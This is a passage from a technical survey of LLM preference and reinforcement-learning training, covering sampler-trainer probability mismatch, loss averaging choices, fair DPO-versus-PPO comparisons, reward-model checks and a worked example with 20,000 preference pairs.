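*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) provides clear evidence that this mismatch can ruin training. It introduces VeXact, a sampler that reproduces the trainer's probabilities exactly, and compares it with vLLM in otherwise identical runs. With plain policy gradient on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, the vLLM run began to deteriorate after 280 steps. Its training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255, and its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition fell from 29.3% to 6.7%. The VeXact run kept improving and reached a training reward of 0.753 and an AIME score of 53.4%.

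GRPO also failed with vLLM when the trainer recomputed the old policy's probabilities, which is the usual method. On a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training reward dropped from 0.87 to 0.40 within 650 steps and eventually fell to nearly zero, while with VeXact it stayed around 0.93. PPO-style clipping didn't prevent the collapse, and the usual KL estimates gave no early warning.

### Why small errors accumulate

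Marek and Ryabinin explain how a tiny mismatch can grow. Suppose every response gets a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. The trainer gives tokens A and B a probability of 50% each, but rounding makes the sampler choose A 52% of the time. The average update to the log-odds of A is then

0.52 × 0.5 − 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.02

instead of zero, so training moves the policy towards the sampler. If the sampler were fixed, this would stop at 52%. But the developer copies the new weights back to the sampler, which may now choose A 54% of the time, and the policy keeps drifting although A earns no more than B.

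This drift also breaks the equivalence between filtered fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A baseline leaves the average gradient unchanged only because ∇ log π averages to zero over the samples, which isn't true when the sampler differs from the trainer. Filtered fine-tuning has no baseline, so its drift is proportional to the average reward. When Marek and Ryabinin made small changes to the sampler's weights, online training with rewards of 1 and 0 was the least stable, and training with rewards centred within each group was the most stable. Centring doesn't remove the drift completely, because the expected advantage still differs from zero partway through a response.

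Mismatch doesn't always harm training. With mildly rounded sampler weights, uncorrected policy gradient stayed stable for 800 steps and did as well as the corrected methods. Marek and Ryabinin struggled to find natural settings where the better corrections differed measurably within a few hours of computing. They attribute this to drift taking time to build up. If they are right, short experiments are a poor guide to long runs.

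*Beyond Precision* (2026) argues that the size of the mismatch depends on the weights training has reached, and that smaller updates can suppress it. This is compatible with the VeXact results, since removing the mismatch can prevent a collapse even if the optimisation makes the mismatch grow. Qi and colleagues also saw the mismatch grow before runs collapsed.

### Correcting the mismatch

Importance correction multiplies each token's update by the trainer's probability for that token divided by the sampler's, usually with a cap on the ratio. According to Lambert, the major open-source frameworks have adopted this correction, and one of them, Open Instruct, caps the ratio at 2. *When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a correction based on the ratio for the whole response, which is less biased but noisier.

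Qi's team proposed changing the number format. Most developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format that covers a very wide range of values but rounds coarsely. The next number it can represent after 1 is about 1.008, compared with about 1.001 in FP16, an older 16-bit format with a narrower range. Switching both programs to FP16 made the mismatch over whole responses about 24 times smaller.

They tested the remedies on 1,460 mathematics problems that a 1.5-billion-parameter model already solved between 20% and 80% of the time. With a sound algorithm, the model should eventually learn to solve nearly all of them.

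| Format | Method | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | GRPO, uncorrected | 73% or 84%, depending on the framework | Collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO, capped correction per token | 82% or 88% | Collapsed |
| BF16 | GRPO, correction per response | 95% | Stable but slow |
| FP16 | Policy gradient with plain importance weights | 99% | Stable |

The FP16 run also reached 39% on AIME 2024, compared with 34% for the stable BF16 run. One reason may be that importance correction fixes the gradient for the trainer's version of the policy, while users get the sampler's version. The corrections for GRPO also add about 25% to the compute used in training because they need an extra pass through the model.

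When Qi and colleagues used FP16 throughout, the algorithms they tested were almost indistinguishable. Some published differences between reinforcement learning algorithms may therefore reflect how well each tolerates rounding errors rather than how well it learns from rewards. But FP16's narrow range may cause problems in very large models, and using FP16 doesn't help when developers round the sampler's weights further to save money.

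Marek and Ryabinin propose score centering, which is better suited to that case. It removes the drift directly by subtracting the average of ∇ log π under the sampler's next-token probabilities. It matched or beat importance correction on models from 0.6 to 30 billion parameters, and its lead grew with heavier rounding of the sampler's weights. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their parameters, have an additional problem because the sampler and trainer may select different parts. *FP8-RL* (2026) describes a remedy that records the sampler's selections and repeats them in the trainer.

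### Averaging over responses or tokens

Even with exact probabilities, code has to combine the losses of individual tokens into one number. Standard GRPO averages over the tokens in each response and then over responses. DAPO, a later variant, averages over all tokens across responses in one step. Dr. GRPO divides each response's summed token loss by the same constant.

Suppose a model writes four answers to a prompt, two correct with an advantage of +1 and two wrong with an advantage of −1. The table gives the weight on each token's log-probability, in thousandths.

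| Answer | Average per response (GRPO) | Average over all tokens (DAPO) |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, 100 tokens | +2.5 | +1 |
| Correct, 400 tokens | +0.625 | +1 |
| Wrong, 100 tokens | −2.5 | −1 |
| Wrong, 400 tokens | −0.625 | −1 |

Averaging per response reinforces short correct answers most strongly and discourages long wrong answers least. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) explains that answers should therefore get shorter when the model is mostly right and longer when it is mostly wrong. It argues that the effect is small in GRPO, where correct and wrong answers roughly balance, and larger in GSPO, a variant that clips whole responses. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) found that GRPO's averaging left wrong answers much longer than correct ones on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, though hard problems may also call for longer answers.

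*What Broke & Why* (2026) gives the opposite advice. It attributes length bias to averaging over all tokens, recommends averaging per response, and says that Dr. GRPO was designed to remove the token-level bias. But Dr. GRPO removes the division by each response's length, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) describes. The log-probability of a response is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the policy gradient weights every token in a response by the full advantage. Dividing by a constant only rescales this gradient, while dividing by each response's own length changes more than its scale.

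Averaging over all tokens also preserves the gradient's direction within a batch, but batches with more tokens get a smaller weight per token. *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) objects that longer answers then have more influence, so the balance between correct and wrong answers depends on their lengths. This is also true of the unmodified policy gradient, so it may be a good reason to choose a different objective, but it isn't an implementation error. Lambert adds that the balance between short and long answers can flip when code splits a batch into smaller parts and sums their gradients.

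DPO involves a similar choice between adding up log-probabilities over the whole response, as the standard loss does, and dividing that sum by the number of tokens, as length-normalised versions do. Dividing is like using a smaller β for longer responses, so the proof that DPO and RLHF share an optimum no longer applies. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), length normalisation makes it harder for a model to gain from length alone, but can make the model worse at following instructions.

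## Choosing a method

A developer can't directly test most premises of the equivalence proofs, but a few questions about the task, the data and the budget can show which premise is most likely to fail. Fair comparisons give a rough idea of how much the choice of method usually matters.

### What makes a comparison fair

In a fair comparison, both methods start from the same model and use the same prompts and preference labels. Researchers put equal effort into tuning each one, including deciding when to stop training, and repeat the runs with several random seeds. The number of sampled responses and the amount of compute should match too, but online methods sample extra responses by design. One solution is to compare the methods twice, once with the same labels and once with the same amount of compute.

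Giving two methods the same number of updates can require giving one of them more passes over the data. *Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (2025) tests a variant of DPO that makes twice as many updates per pass as ordinary DPO. The researchers gave ordinary DPO a second pass to equalise the updates, but its scores fell. A baseline with equal updates can therefore be weaker than one with fewer, so a fair test should report the better of the two.

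### DPO and PPO on the same preferences

In *Is DPO Superior to PPO for LLM Alignment?* (Xu, Fu and colleagues, 2024), PPO outperformed DPO on chat, safety and programming. In the chat experiment, human raters preferred PPO's responses in 45% of comparisons and DPO's in 29%, and rated the rest as ties.

Xu's team did not tune the two methods equally, though. They tried several batch sizes for DPO but kept its learning rate fixed. They trained DPO for two passes on the chat data and PPO for five, keeping the PPO checkpoint with the best validation score. They also improved PPO step by step, which made a large difference on APPS, a programming benchmark. Given five attempts at each introductory problem, a 34-billion-parameter model solved 38.6% after SFT. Basic PPO lowered this to 18.0%, while the improved version raised it to 44.4%. DPO on the model's own samples reached 34.2%, so the comparison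 would have favoured DPO if the team had used basic PPO.

Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, came closer to a fair test. They tried several settings for each method in pilot runs, then trained Tülu 2 13B, an open model from Ai2, with each method on the same five datasets. The scores are averages over six benchmark categories, and the model scored 56.8 before preference training.

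| Preference data | DPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| StackExchange | 56.7 | 57.3 |
| Chatbot Arena | 54.7 | 55.9 |
| HH-RLHF | 57.8 | 57.9 |
| Nectar | 58.4 | 58.7 |
| UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 62.2 |

PPO beat DPO on every dataset, but only by 0.7 points on average. Elsewhere, the paper reports a different score, 61.7, for the same PPO setup on UltraFeedback, so a 0.7-point gap is not much larger than the variation between runs. The choice of data mattered far more than the choice of method, since DPO's score ranged from 51.5 to 61.0 across 14 datasets. The methods differed more on some individual skills, with PPO 2.9 points better at coding and 2.3 at safety, but 2.5 points worse at truthfulness.

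Results for Llama 3 8B were similar, with 64.1 for DPO and 64.9 for PPO with a reward model of the same size. (One sentence in the paper says that DPO did better, but the scores show the reverse.)

Direct methods, the DPO-like losses that need no reward model, also perform similarly after tuning. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025) compared eight of them in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On summarisation, seven of the eight had win rates between 90% and 93%.

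The type of loss did matter for Llama 3.1 8B on general instructions. Four of the methods, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, use a pairwise loss, which depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. These scored 19.0 to 21.5 on Arena-Hard. The other four use a pointwise loss, which pushes the preferred response up and the rejected one down separately, and scored 13.5 to 17.3. Gorbatovski's team suggest that pointwise losses waste capacity on shifting the scores of all responses to a prompt together. The two groups were much closer on a 3-billion-parameter model.

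Tuning could matter more than either distinction. Adding a β parameter to one pointwise method that originally had none raised its win rate on summaries by 43 points. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) recommends SimPO as the default for most practitioners, but in this comparison SimPO's lead over DPO on Arena-Hard was within the margin of error for Llama 3.1 8B. A developer who already has a well-tuned DPO setup has little reason to switch to SimPO.

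### Is there a reliable checker or a simple reward?

If a program can mark answers, training on fresh samples is the best-supported choice, and the loss matters less. In mathematics, online DPO and GRPO performed about equally well, as did GRPO and filtered fine-tuning with samples from the current policy. RFT on a single batch scored 8 to 11 points lower than GRPO in Chaudhry's experiments. The evidence is fairly strong for mathematics with models of up to 8 billion parameters. It is weaker for programming, where Xu and colleagues found that DPO on the model's own samples did much worse than PPO, although test cases gave both methods nearly perfect feedback.

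The checker has to be very accurate on hard problems. Suppose it accepts every correct answer and 1% of wrong ones. If the model solves a problem 2% of the time, about a third of the answers that pass are wrong. Reading a few dozen passing answers to hard problems is a quick way to estimate this share.

Another check is the pass rate by difficulty. The developer samples eight answers to each of a few hundred problems before training, groups the problems by how many answers pass, and repeats the test afterwards. The average pass rate can rise even if a method improves only on easy problems. The groups also show how many prompts can contribute to training, because neither GRPO nor DPO learns from a prompt whose answers all pass or all fail. In the mathematics data that Lanchantin and colleagues used, this removed roughly half the prompts. A problem with eight failures may still be solvable,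 since a model that solves a problem 5% of the time will fail all eight attempts 66% of the time.

When no checker can verify responses, the choice depends on whether judging a response is easier than writing one. To test this, the developer can train a small and a large reward model on the same preference pairs. If the small model is about as accurate as the large one on held-out pairs, that is weak evidence for online training.

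### Did a similar model write the preference pairs?

DPO is more sensitive than PPO to preference pairs that are unlike the model's own writing. Xu and colleagues trained Llama 2 7B on a public safety dataset after ordinary instruction tuning. With DPO, 55.4% of the model's responses were safe, compared with 99.5% with PPO. Fine-tuning on the dataset's safe responses before DPO raised the DPO result to 71.8%, but this step also teaches safety directly, so the gain can't be due entirely to a better match between the pairs and the model's writing.

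They then replaced the stored pairs with the model's own samples, labelled by a reward model. One round of DPO on these raised the share of safe responses to 86.7%, and four rounds raised it to 99.9%. However, the responses were less helpful than after DPO on the stored pairs.

In Swamy and colleagues' experiments, online DPO no longer outperformed offline DPO when the offline pairs were generated by the SFT model. Together, these results are good evidence for using at least some of the model's own samples. If the developer can't collect any, SFT on the preferred responses before DPO is a sensible substitute, though the evidence for it is weaker.

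Before training, the developer can compare the average log-probability per token that the model assigns to the preferred responses with the average it assigns to its own samples. A large gap is a warning, since Liu and colleagues got significantly worse results from the quarter of their offline data to which the model assigned the lowest probability.

Developers can detect likelihood displacement during DPO by tracking the log-probability of preferred responses in held-out pairs. A sharp fall can be harmless, so they should read new samples before changing the training. If the samples are bad, adding an SFT term to the loss can help. Lanchantin and colleagues found that the term brought no benefit in online DPO on mathematics, where the log-probability fell little.

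The DPO loss also doesn't measure how far the policy has moved on responses outside the dataset. The developer can estimate this by sampling a few hundred responses from the trained policy and using them to compute its approximate KL divergence from the reference model. If the divergence keeps rising after the samples stop improving in quality, a larger β or an earlier checkpoint is likely to be better.

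### Is the reward model or the policy weaker?

In theory, RLHF is the better choice when only the policy lacks capacity, and DPO when only the reward model does, but experiments on a deliberately weakened GPT-2-large are weak evidence that this holds for a modern model. A large difference in size between the policy and the reward model is still worth noticing, as in an early RLHF system cited by Shi and colleagues, which had a policy of 175 billion parameters and a reward model of only 6 billion.

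Measured accuracy is a better guide. The developer trains an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the same pairs, then tests the explicit reward and the policy's implicit reward on the same held-out split. If the two rewards disagree on a quarter of 1,000 held-out pairs, an accuracy gap of less than about 3 percentage points could easily be due to chance. The test pairs should cover the subjects that matter to the developer, since explicit rewards have done better on familiar chat data and implicit ones on unfamiliar mathematics and code.

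A reward that is accurate on stored pairs may still rank the model's own responses poorly. Best-of-N selection tests this more directly. The model writes, say, 16 responses to each of a few hundred prompts, and an independent judge compares the response each reward scores highest with one chosen at random. If a reward's top-scoring responses are no better than the random ones, that reward is not worth optimising.

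Ivison and colleagues ran this test with four explicit reward models before using each of them for PPO.

| Reward model | RewardBench | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 56.9 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixed data | 79.8 | 58.3 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 61.1 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixed data | 73.9 | 60.6 | 61.8 |

The reward model that did best in the best-of-16 test also produced the best policy after PPO training, while the one with the highest RewardBench score produced the worst. But the model that came last in best-of-16 produced the second-best PPO policy, so the test is better at finding a useless reward model than at ranking several decent ones. Best-of-16 also stays close to the starting policy, with a KL divergence of at most 1.84 (log 16 − 15/16), whereas Song and colleagues' trained policies reached 27 to 69. Best-of-N therefore can't reveal the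 over-optimisation that may come later in training.

### How much sampling is affordable?

A developer who can't sample new responses should use DPO or another pairwise direct method. For a developer who can sample once, the evidence favours labelling the new responses with a reward model and running DPO on them. With more sampling, semi-online DPO is a good compromise, although training on general instructions seems to need more frequent refreshes than training on mathematics.

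PPO scores slightly higher on average, but it can take much longer to train. In experiments by Ivison and colleagues, DPO on UltraFeedback took 9 hours, while PPO took three days after 10 hours of reward-model training. Generating responses accounted for more than 95% of PPO's training time. They cut one PPO run from 60 hours to 12 by sampling for more prompts at once, but its score fell from 61.7 to 61.1, almost exactly DPO's score. Better sampling software should narrow the gap, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* puts PPO at four to eight times the cost of direct methods.

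### Which earlier abilities must the model keep?

There is good evidence that training on fresh samples usually causes less forgetting than SFT at common settings. But Joshi and colleagues removed much of the difference by lowering SFT's learning rate and batch size, so it makes sense to try that before using reinforcement learning just to prevent forgetting.

A model can lose an ability that the new reward ignores or undermines, even when it trains on fresh samples. When Lanchantin and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on general instructions with online DPO, its accuracy on MATH500 fell from 47.4% to 35.0%. When they mixed in math problems and used a checker to grade the answers, accuracy rose to 57.3%, and scores on general instructions were slightly higher. A developer who needs to keep an ability should include training prompts that exercise it, whichever method they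 choose.

Abilities can also peak at different points in training. Ivison and colleagues found that AlpacaEval 2 scores kept rising during three passes of PPO, while scores on a test of following precise instructions peaked after half a pass and scores on grade-school mathematics peaked after one. Testing several checkpoints on the abilities that matter takes far less compute than another training run.

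### What open recipes use

Lambert's textbook, in its November 2026 edition, describes two kinds of recent training recipe. Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both open models from 2025, were trained with direct preference training on pairs written entirely by other models, with the preferred responses from Qwen3-32B and the rejected ones from the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B. The two teams chose this pairing independently. The theory behind it, called delta learning, is that the difference between the two responses matters more than which models wrote them.

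This seems to contradict the case for using a model's own samples, as well as Tülu 3's earlier finding that some responses needed to come from the model being trained. Pairs from other models can work when one response is reliably much better than the other. But the success of a full recipe doesn't show whether the model's own samples would have worked even better.

Several large models released in 2026 use multi-teacher on-policy distillation. After general SFT, the developers train separate specialists for areas such as coding, using more SFT and a lot of reinforcement learning. On-policy distillation then combines the specialists' skills in a single student model. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash was the first model with a published account of the process. Kimi K3 was distilled from nine specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra were each distilled from more than ten. Practice still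 varies. GLM-5, for example, goes through three stages of reinforcement learning before distillation.

Lambert nevertheless advises most practitioners to start with direct methods on synthetic preferences, because they are simple and allow quick experiments with the data. He considers them only slightly worse than reinforcement learning, but expects the gap to last as developers invest more in reinforcement learning for reasoning. Lambert co-authored Ivison's study, so his view is not independent of it.

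### A case with 20,000 pairs

Suppose a developer has an instruction-tuned model with 8 billion parameters, 20,000 preference pairs written by other models, and only enough computing time for one round of sampling. This limit on sampling rules out PPO and GRPO. The developer can run DPO on the stored pairs, run DPO on newly sampled pairs, or leave the model unchanged.

Skipping preference training is a serious option. In Ivison and colleagues' comparison, training on 20,465 Chatbot Arena pairs, also written by other models, improved instruction following but lowered the overall average with both DPO and PPO. The average fell mainly because the safety score dropped from 91.8 to 67.3 with DPO and to 79.4 with PPO. The number of pairs probably wasn't the problem, since DPO on a similarly sized part of UltraFeedback raised the average from 56.8 to 57.9. The developer should therefore read a sample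 of the pairs before training and check what the labels reward.

The developer next sets aside 1,000 pairs whose prompts don't appear in the rest, and trains an explicit reward model and a DPO policy on the other 19,000. If the starting model assigns very low probability to the preferred responses, the developer should do a light round of SFT on them before DPO. The DPO policy is both a candidate for the final model and the source of the implicit reward.

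Sampling eight responses to each of 19,000 prompts would produce 152,000 responses. A best-of-16 test of both rewards on 300 prompts needs about 3% as many and is worth running first. If neither reward beats random choice, more sampling is unlikely to help, and the money would be better spent on new labels. Another option is a released reward model, which could add information that the 20,000 pairs lack but would also bring in other people's preferences.

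If one of the rewards passes, the developer uses it to pick the best and worst response to each prompt, then runs DPO on these new pairs. For prompts with checkable answers, a program should label the responses instead. The DPO policy can write the responses if its KL divergence and samples look healthy. Otherwise the starting model should write them. If the budget limits only the total number of responses, several smaller batches, each from the latest policy, would probably work better than one large one.

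This round will probably improve the model, but the size of the improvement is hard to predict. In Lanchantin and colleagues' experiments, one batch of samples nearly doubled a similar model's AlpacaEval 2 win rate. However, they used a strong released reward model, and one trained on 19,000 pairs will probably be less accurate.

Finally, the developer compares the starting model and both DPO models, using a judge that did none of the labelling and separate tests of safety and any other abilities that matter. Both DPO runs should get the same number of tuning attempts. If the model trained on new samples leads by only a point or so, the developer should repeat the runs with other random seeds before starting another round.
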